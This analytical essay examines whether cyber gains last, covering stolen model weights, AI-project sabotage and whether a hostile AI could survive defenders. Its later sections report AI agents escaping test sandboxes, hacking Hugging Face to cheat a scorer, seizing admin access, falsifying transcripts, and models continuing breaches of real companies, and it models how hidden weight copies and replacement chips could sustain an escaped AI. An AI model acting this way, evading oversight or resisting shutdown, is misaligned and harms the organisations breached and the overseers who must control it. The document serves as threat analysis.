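One proposition is that cyberattacks have small, reversible effects. Lohn agreed that most had been closer to a nuisance than a disaster, but he warned against assuming this would continue. The most capable states have been at relative peace with one another and may have held back. AI could give terrorists skills they have so far lacked. It could also make recovery harder if it replaces the people who now take over when computers fail, as Ukraine's crews did by closing breakers manually. But defenders will have better tools too, and they can keep their most dangerous equipment off the network.

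Lohn expected AI to make superiority in cyberspace even more fleeting, because software would change faster and a country with few expert hackers could get comparable expertise from a model. The country with the most advanced AI might be only a few innovations away from having obsolete technology.

His reasoning depends on rivals getting comparable AI. A developer that kept its best models to itself and used them to make better ones could stay ahead for longer. AI may also make some thefts worse. Governments keep secrets in separate compartments, so a spy who gets into one learns little about the others. Lohn warned that if someone trains a model on secrets from all the compartments, copying that model would be similar to stealing everything in its training data.

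### Three routes to a lasting advantage

A temporary lead can become a lasting advantage in three ways:

- Compounding: the gain helps its holder make further gains.
- Lasting loss: the rival loses something that it cannot rebuild in time.
- An outside act: the attacker uses the lead to do something outside the network that nobody can reverse.

A repair is in time if it ends before the contest does. A two-year repair is quick enough if two companies will compete for another twenty years, but too slow if one of them will win within a year.

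### What a stolen model is worth in a race

Suppose a company is six months behind the leading AI developer. It steals the leader's newest model and draws level. From then on it advances at a fraction s of the leader's pace. If we measure the gap in months of the leader's progress, it grows by 1 − s every month, so a gap of g months returns after

g / (1 − s) months

| Thief's pace, as a share of the leader's | Time until the six-month gap returns |
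|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months |
| 70% | 20 months |
| 80% | 30 months |
| 90% | 60 months |
| 100% | Never |

The thief still benefits from the theft after the old gap returns. After 20 months at 70% of the leader's pace, it is six months behind, but without the theft it would be 12 months behind.

This calculation assumes that the thief can build on the stolen model, not just run it. RAND's work on weights and insights suggests that the weights alone may not be enough for that. If the thief can only run the model, the leader regains its six-month lead in six months. Meanwhile, the thief's own research, still progressing at 70% of the leader's pace from its old starting point, takes about 8.6 months (6 / 0.7) to produce a model as good as the stolen one. After that, the thief is where it would have been without the theft, unless it has used the stolen model to gain something that lasts.

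An obvious use of the stolen model is AI research, where it could write code, suggest experiments and check results. If this help raised the thief's pace from 70% to 90% of the leader's, the old gap would take 60 months to return instead of 20. At 110% of the leader's pace, the thief would be six months ahead after 60 months.

Stealing the leader's model means the thief no longer has a worse model, but it doesn't put the thief ahead, because the leader's researchers already have the same one. To progress faster than the leader, the thief would also need something like more chips, better researchers or fewer limits on what it lets the model do.

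### Does AI research speed itself up?

Whether a stolen lead compounds depends on how much improvements in AI help people improve it further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback. It defines algorithmic efficiency, A, by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of ability, so A doubles when the computing needed halves.

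A higher A affects further progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable AI, which can help with the search. In simpler notation than theirs, the combined effect is

E = a + b × c

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when A rises by 1%, leaving aside any help from better AI. The terms b and c describe that help. AI capability rises by c when A rises by 1%, and the rate of new improvements rises by b when capability rises by 1%. All three terms hold the number of researchers and the amount of computing fixed.

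If E is above 1, progress speeds up without more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If E is below 1, progress slows unless someone keeps adding people or chips. In older industries from farming to semiconductors, where no AI helps with the research, E equals a and is well below 1.

The same model shows what a theft would do. If E stays constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to

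A^(E − 1)

Suppose stolen methods double a company's algorithmic efficiency. If E is 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency then falls by about 29%, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. The company is still better off than it would have been without the theft, but its advantage gradually shrinks. If E is 1, the growth rate stays the same. If E is 1.5, the growth rate rises by about 41%, so the advantage keeps growing.

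The available data suggest that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that it would if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises models' results on many tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since AI coding agents arrived is about 9%. They think the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

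Even a 9% productivity gain per point could help the thief a great deal. If the stolen model scores five points higher than the thief's own, and the gains compound, the thief's researchers become about 54% more productive.

Neither the 15% nor the 9% is precise. The lower figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be wrong. The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues cite published estimates for the whole development process that include 3.5-fold and tenfold gains a year. They found no data on how much computing power AI companies use to run models that do research. The true figures could be further apart, or we may already have passed the threshold.

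Several bottlenecks could also weaken the feedback. One is chips, which researchers need to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips may be unable to test most of the ideas a stolen model generates.

AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI reduces the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency can then at most double, because the other stage still needs as much computing as before. Progress would come in a spurt and then slow down. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at the work that makes a country rich or powerful.

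Strong feedback would help the leader too. If both sides have equally good models and methods, the side with more chips and researchers will move ahead, and it will make more progress each month than it used to. The leader can also sell its model and spend the revenue on more chips. A thief may not be able to sell a stolen model openly, although a government could still use it domestically.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

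A state that is behind can try to slow the leader instead of copying from it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten to do this. They argue that a state which alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could threaten the survival of every other state, and that a state which lost control of such a system would also endanger the others. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage any project that seems about to produce one.

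Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They consider such sabotage relatively easy and think the stand-off already exists. They propose that states keep it stable by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside.

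These methods are meant to stop anyone's temporary lead from becoming lasting, but a state could also use them to overtake a rival. Whether it succeeded would depend on how long it delayed the rival's work. Suppose the follower is again six months behind and works at 70% of the leader's pace. To catch up, it would have to stop the leader's work completely for about 8.6 months. Once the leader resumed, the six-month gap would return after 20 months. Just to keep the gap from growing, the follower would have to halt the leader's work 30% of the time, or about 3.6 months a year.

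Most cyberattacks on a training run would probably cause much shorter delays. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restart after a crash and lose only the work since the last copy. Corruption that goes unnoticed at first would cause a longer delay, because the developer has to find out when it began. If an intruder corrupted the training three weeks before anyone noticed, and the investigation took another two weeks, the leader would lose five weeks. The follower in the example would gain 3.5 weeks on the leader, which the leader would win back in about 12 weeks.

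Damage to equipment could last much longer. If attackers destroyed the large transformers that supply a data centre and the owner had no spares, the owner might wait more than two years for new ones. The work could move to other sites, but only if they had enough free chips. There appears to be no public case of a state sabotaging a leading AI project in any of these ways, so we can still only guess how easy it would be.

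Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state relying on sabotage would have to strike first, to stop its rival from building something.

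A rival would also have to know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that rivals can't reliably see how close a project is to a dangerous breakthrough. They might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late.

Gartzke's earlier work contrasts cyber capabilities with American stealth aircraft, which remained almost as effective after other countries learned about them in the 1990s because countermeasures took a long time to develop. A government that proves it can disrupt a data centre helps the owner find and fix the weakness, so Gartzke called such capabilities "use and lose". By this reasoning, a secret way into a data centre is useful for causing a delay but not for making a threat. A missile is better for making threats, but firing one could start a war.

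Deterrence may not require proof. Lohn observed that governments already take account of their rivals' hacking teams without knowing exactly what those teams can do. A developer that expects repeated sabotage from a skilled opponent might go more slowly even if it never finds an intruder. It might also spread its work across more sites and hide it better, which would make the stand-off less stable.

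### Using the lead outside the network

An attacker may need only a few hours to change something permanently. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor under construction in Syria. According to Smeets's account, which Israel has not confirmed, hackers had fed Syria's air defences a false picture so that non-stealth jets could fly in unseen. Syria could correct its radar picture soon afterwards, but it had lost the reactor.

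Such a plan can also be risky. If the air defences had worked during the raid, the pilots might have flown into missiles. Smeets distinguishes this kind of operation, where the military action depends on the cyberattack, from one where the two contribute to the same goal. He puts Russia's 2008 war with Georgia in the second group. Georgia's central bank stopped electronic services for 11 days, according to Healey. The bank and the websites recovered, but Russian troops remained in two Georgian regions. Russia was so much stronger that it would probably have won without the hackers, so the cyberattacks may have added little to its lasting gain.

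Commercial acts can also turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. A company that hacks a competitor and reads its bid can undercut it and win a long contract. No rival seems to have gained a lasting advantage from Colonial Pipeline's five-day shutdown, but one that was ready to sign up Colonial's customers might have kept some of them for years.

AI could make it easier to time such acts. An attacker who wants to cause an outage on a particular day now usually has to break in months earlier and hope nobody finds the implant. Lohn suggested that attackers with capable AI could break in when they needed to. Defenders would then have less warning, but attackers would feel less pressure to strike early for fear of losing access.

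### Which gains can last

The table applies the three routes to each kind of gain. The answers assume the attacker still has a competing rival, since a criminal without a rival has no one to gain a lead over.

| Gain | Does it compound? | Does the rival lose something it cannot rebuild in time? | Can it make an irreversible outside act possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied files | Sometimes. Files from several victims can be more useful together. | Only their secrecy. The rival still has the files. | Yes. A stolen plan can decide a battle or a bid. |
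| Model weights | Somewhat. The model speeds up research, but probably not enough to sustain acceleration. | Only exclusive possession. The rival can still run and improve the model. | Yes, if the thief acts before others have a model as good. |
| Algorithmic insights | Yes, if later methods build on them and the thief has enough chips. | Only exclusive use of them. | Not directly. The thief has to train a model first. |
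| Destroyed data | No. The attacker has nothing to build on. | Sometimes. An offline copy limits the loss, but nobody can repeat past observations. | Yes, while the victim is restoring its systems. |
| Broken machines | No. The attacker's own equipment is no better. | Sometimes. Spares make repair quick, but a large transformer can take years to replace. | Yes, and the attacker may have months to act. |
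| Implants | A little. One foothold can lead to others, but discovery can expose them all. | Usually not. The owner can replace the infected devices. | Yes. The attacker can choose when to cause an outage. |
| Stolen money | Yes, if the thief invests it in more hackers or chips. | Rarely. A large victim can usually absorb the loss. | Yes. The thief keeps what the money has bought. |
| Hijacked computing power | Rarely. The owner can switch the machines off. | No. The owner gets the machines back and loses only time on them. | Briefly, for instance to run an attack. |

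Some of these gains also complement each other. A group can use stolen money to rent the chips needed to run stolen weights, and stolen insights can help it train a successor when the weights become outdated. With all three, it could stay close to the leader for much longer than the six months that the weights alone would give it in the catch-up example.

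## What would a hostile AI keep after defenders responded?

The rivals in the catch-up examples were states or companies of roughly similar size. The contest would be much less even for an AI system that turned against its developers, or for a criminal group that used an AI system to attack everybody else. Either attacker could strike first, but it would then face every company and government whose computers it had broken into or might break into next. These defenders would be slow to agree on a response, but together they would have far more computing power than the attacker.

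There appears to be no public case of an AI system attempting this. The evidence comes from tests of particular skills and from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into real organisations' systems while trying to pass a test.

### What the attacker could hold

Defenders would find it hardest to take back copies of the AI's weights, because nobody can recall a copied file. A copy can't plan an attack or write code until it runs on enough chips, and something has to start it, such as a human accomplice, another AI or a simple program left on an ordinary computer. Storing a terabyte costs about $20 a month at ordinary cloud prices, and the provider will eventually delete the file if nobody pays.

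One surviving copy can matter later. If an AI has hidden 20 copies in unrelated places, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one, there is an 88% chance that at least one survives. If they have a 99% chance of finding each, the chance that one survives is still 18%. Defenders' odds would improve if finding one copy led them to others, as it might. But they wouldn't know how many copies there were, so they could never be sure they had found them all.

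Someone might restart the copy years later, when chips are cheaper and fewer people are looking for it. By then the defenders would have better models, but the unchanged copy would be just as dangerous to a target whose security had not improved, such as a small water utility with old equipment.

An attacker that has a copy can use money to get the hardware to run it. If one copy needs 16 chips at $3 an hour each, it costs about $420,000 a year to run, so $1 million would pay for more than two years. A hostile group could rent the chips in a member's name, but that would give the police someone to trace. An AI acting alone would need a false identity or a paid helper. Hijacked chips cost nothing, but the attacker would lose them once their owners noticed.

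Implants run on the victims' own computers, so they can keep working after the AI that planted them has lost its hardware. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. If the agent had run them, the copying could have continued after the agent stopped.

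Damage also remains after the attacker loses its hardware, but it benefits the AI only if it weakens someone who could stop the AI. Wrecking a city's electrical transformers could be a catastrophe for residents without hindering a cloud company's search of its servers for copies of the AI, unless those transformers also supply the servers.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on skills they would need to replicate across the internet. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, which involve obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new hardware and keep access to it.

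UK AISI tested these skills separately and, where possible, simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors. It reasons that a model probably can't replicate on its own if it can't do all the tasks, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all will succeed. If four stages were independent and a model got through each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. It could try again, but each attempt would risk discovery. These appear to be AISI's latest published results, and models have improved a lot since.

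It is easier for an AI to copy itself once than to keep replicating. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported successful copying, counting only copies that had the same functions as the original and so could potentially copy themselves again. In *SOCK*, Raizada and Chavarria (2025) also measured whether replication persisted across different computing environments. They found significant obstacles, including models' difficulty retaining context.

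In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined copying with hacking. Its agents had to break into another computer and start a working copy there. *Language models can autonomously hack* gives these success rates:

| Model doing the hacking | Weights copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
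| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download. The highest success rate therefore measures how well Opus could install another model, not whether Opus could escape. Palisade had also deliberately made the target computers vulnerable. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals automating familiar attacks than about an AI getting out of control.

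The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reported that Palisade also built a simulator, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That means the number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, but a real attacker would run out of machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough to run a copy. If the copies ran Qwen, as they did in the experiment, they would presumably also be worse at hacking than Opus and spread more slowly.

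Anthropic has since examined whether an AI could run without data centres. Its researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 connected Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, according to *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 25,000 words a day. A network of such boxes could write phishing emails, but would take over four minutes to produce a 100-token command.

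In a second experiment, a larger model called GLM-5.2 tried to spread a smaller one across eight virtual Android devices that the researchers had made easy to enter. It reached all eight in four trials and seven in the fifth. The small model didn't spread itself, although the researchers estimated that small models might be able to by the end of 2026. In mid-October, Hetzscholdt (2026) noted in *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously* that fully independent replication was still unproven.

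If small models become able to spread, defenders will find them harder to locate. A cloud company can inspect its data centres, but nobody is in charge of the world's TV boxes, and few owners would notice if theirs ran slowly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The AI evaluation organisation METR published a report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have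 wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could cheat it.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July. They took passwords and keys, some private data and four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

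Hugging Face could replace its keys, and had already replaced two of them when OpenAI called on 20 July. It can't make the copied code and data secret again, especially since the agents had placed some of the private material in public datasets. The agents kept very little. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, and an agent that has stopped running can't use what it took. OpenAI doesn't list any of its models' weights among the things the agents took.

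The agents' access to OpenAI's own systems was more persistent. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents in an earlier test had made themselves administrators of the shared service. It took the service offline, revoked their credentials and by the next day had blocked the paths they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents found another way to leave messages for one another.

Some of those agents had been trained while an earlier message board was in use. OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, which probably made the idea more obvious to them. Cleaning a server doesn't remove what a model has learned, so the model may look for a new route as soon as it runs again.

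On 19 July agents from a different OpenAI model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. They could issue themselves new credentials whenever they liked, so they didn't need an implant. OpenAI began its main clean-up the next day, so this episode doesn't show what survived the clean-up.

OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 stores of messages and began rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down. Six days later, on 29 July, they found and stopped one more version, even though OpenAI was searching its own computers and could switch off anything it found. Defenders searching thousands of other organisations' computers would presumably miss more.

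OpenAI describes no foothold that survived the rebuild. Wijk and colleagues can't confirm that none did, because their investigation covered neither the later attack on OpenAI's systems nor the repairs. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a second record that the agents couldn't alter. Without such a record, an investigator who relies on an agent's transcript may miss some of what the agent left behind.

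The incident is good evidence of how fast AI agents can gain access, but weak evidence of how much a hostile AI could keep, because these agents were trying to pass a test rather than survive. An AI that expected a clean-up would have had a reason to hide copies of itself before it started.

### The breaches that Anthropic found

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

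Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and keys from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after recognising the company was probably real. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it realised the target was real.

The third model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of programs written in Python. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages. Mythos obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. PyPI's security system removed the package, but that couldn't undo what the package had done on the 15 systems or make the stolen credentials secret again.

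None of the models copied itself out. Mythos also tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could register an email account. All of them failed, but it found an email provider that didn't ask for a number. AISI's models did comparatively well at simplified tests of obtaining money, but this failure shows that the real task can be harder.

The delay in discovering the breaches is more worrying. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed the breaches. An attacker that wanted to stay in their networks could have had up to three months to prepare for attempts to remove it.

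### The case for the defenders

People who expect the defenders to win point out that an attacker gradually loses the machines it hijacks, while a company that owns a data centre keeps its machines. The attacker has to keep breaking into new machines just to stay the same size, and each break-in may expose it.

The defenders can also use their larger share of computing power to run many more copies of an equally good model to search for flaws and intruders. OpenAI has already used its own models to look for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure. The defenders can train better models, while an attacker with scattered, slowly connected chips may be unable to train a replacement for its current model. The attacker also has to hide, so it can't use all the computing power it holds.

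On this view, slow coordination matters less than it seems. Each owner can secure its own machines without a treaty, and a few cloud companies control a large share of the chips that big models need. If those companies check who their customers are, the attacker loses its best source of hardware even if most other defenders do nothing.

Defenders can also lose early and still win a long contest. RAND has argued that even a modest advantage in resilience could let firms or nations that lose the sprint to develop advanced AI pull ahead later. RAND was writing about competition between those groups, but the argument also applies when defenders can rebuild and an attacker can't.

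### The case for surprise

Those who fear a surprise attack reply that the defenders' computing power helps only once the defenders know what is happening and have agreed how to use it. Until then, most of their chips are being used to answer customers' questions or train new products. In an exercise that RAND ran four times with different participants, a massive cyberattack hit the United States and the government struggled to work out who was responsible. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack only after about a week of game time.

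The July incidents fit this concern. Agents gained control of several Hugging Face clusters within a day, but OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own models until 20 July. OpenAI had received a warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. The staff on duty traced the activity to a test and advised that nobody needed to stop it.

The attacker may need only one success, and it doesn't have to win the longer contest with defenders or even survive it. It could publish a dangerous secret, destroy records that nobody can recreate, or turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. If it does any of these on the third day, taking away all its hardware on the tenth won't undo the result.

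An attacker can also take computing power from the defenders. If it starts with 1% as much as they have and seizes 1% of their machines, it doubles its capacity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents, the Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI says the agents gained administrator control in only part of its research environment and did not affect its products or customer data. The agents also appear not to have used that hardware to run extra copies of themselves.

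Blocking an attacker may only make it look for another way in. In October 2026 about 40 agents run by Trajectory Labs, a research company, began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs a well-known mathematics test. When the researchers switched them to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution, found the real server and reconnected, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). When they were blocked again, they tried other routes. The researchers had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up, so the case shows that such agents can do this under orders but not that they would choose to.

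The case for surprise is weakest when it has to name a decisive act, because most irreversible gains wouldn't stop defenders from responding. An AI that steals a million medical records keeps them, but defenders can still shut it down. To prevent that, it would need a gain that left them unable or unwilling to respond, such as control of something they can't live without. None of the 2026 incidents came close to producing such a gain.

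### An attacker with 1% of the computing power

Suppose the defenders have 10 million AI chips and the attacker has 100,000, or 1% as many. The attacker can run 6,250 copies of a large model, at 16 chips per copy. The defenders find and remove half of its chips at the end of every month.

If the hostile AI can't replace the chips it loses, it has about 1,560 left after six months and 24 after twelve. After thirteen months it has 12, too few to run a single copy of itself. Starting with twice as many chips would give it only one more month.

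The result changes completely if the attacker can find new hardware. The table shows the attacker's computing power as a percentage of the defenders', and the defenders' computing power stays constant.

| New chips each month, as a share of those it held | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016% | 0.0002% | Almost nothing |
| 40% | 0.53% | 0.28% | 0.08% |
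| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 60% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 9.8% |

The attacker shrinks if it replaces 40% of its chips a month and grows if it replaces 60%. Whether it wears out therefore depends on whether replacements keep up with losses, and the starting share of 1% has almost no influence. (If the defenders' total doubled every year, an attacker that only replaced its losses would fall to 0.5% after a year.)

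Replacing losses is much easier for a small attacker. Renting 100,000 chips at $3 an hour costs about $216 million a month, so even $2.5 billion would last less than a year. An attacker reduced to 32 chips would pay about $69,000 a month to rent them and need only 16 new ones a month to stay at that size. Defenders could therefore shrink a large attacker quite quickly but still be unable to eliminate the small one that remains.

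A surprise attack depends on a different quantity, the total computing the attacker can do before it loses its hardware. Let H be the number of chips it starts with, d the share it loses each month without replacement, and T the number of extra months before the first removal. Its total, in chip-months, can never exceed

H × (T + 1/d)

If an attacker starts with 100,000 chips and loses half of its remaining chips each month, with no extra delay before the defenders notice, its total computing stays below 200,000 chip-months. The defenders' 10 million chips do that much in about 14 hours. But if the irreversible act needs only 150,000 chip-months, the attacker finishes it at the end of the second month. If the act needs 300,000, the attacker never finishes unless the defenders take two months longer to notice, in which case it finishes by the end of the third month.

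Early detection is especially valuable. Starting removals one month sooner cuts the attacker's total by 100,000 chip-months, while raising the monthly removal rate from 50% to 80% cuts it by 75,000.

The defenders' 10 million chips don't appear in the formula. They help only if the defenders use them to notice the attack sooner, remove more of the attacker's hardware or keep the attacker from finding more, whereas they would count directly in a race to train the better model. The July incidents give some idea of the delay in noticing an attack, which was about a week for OpenAI and up to three months for Anthropic. Nobody has measured how fast defenders could remove hardware from an AI that was trying to survive, or how fast that AI could find more.
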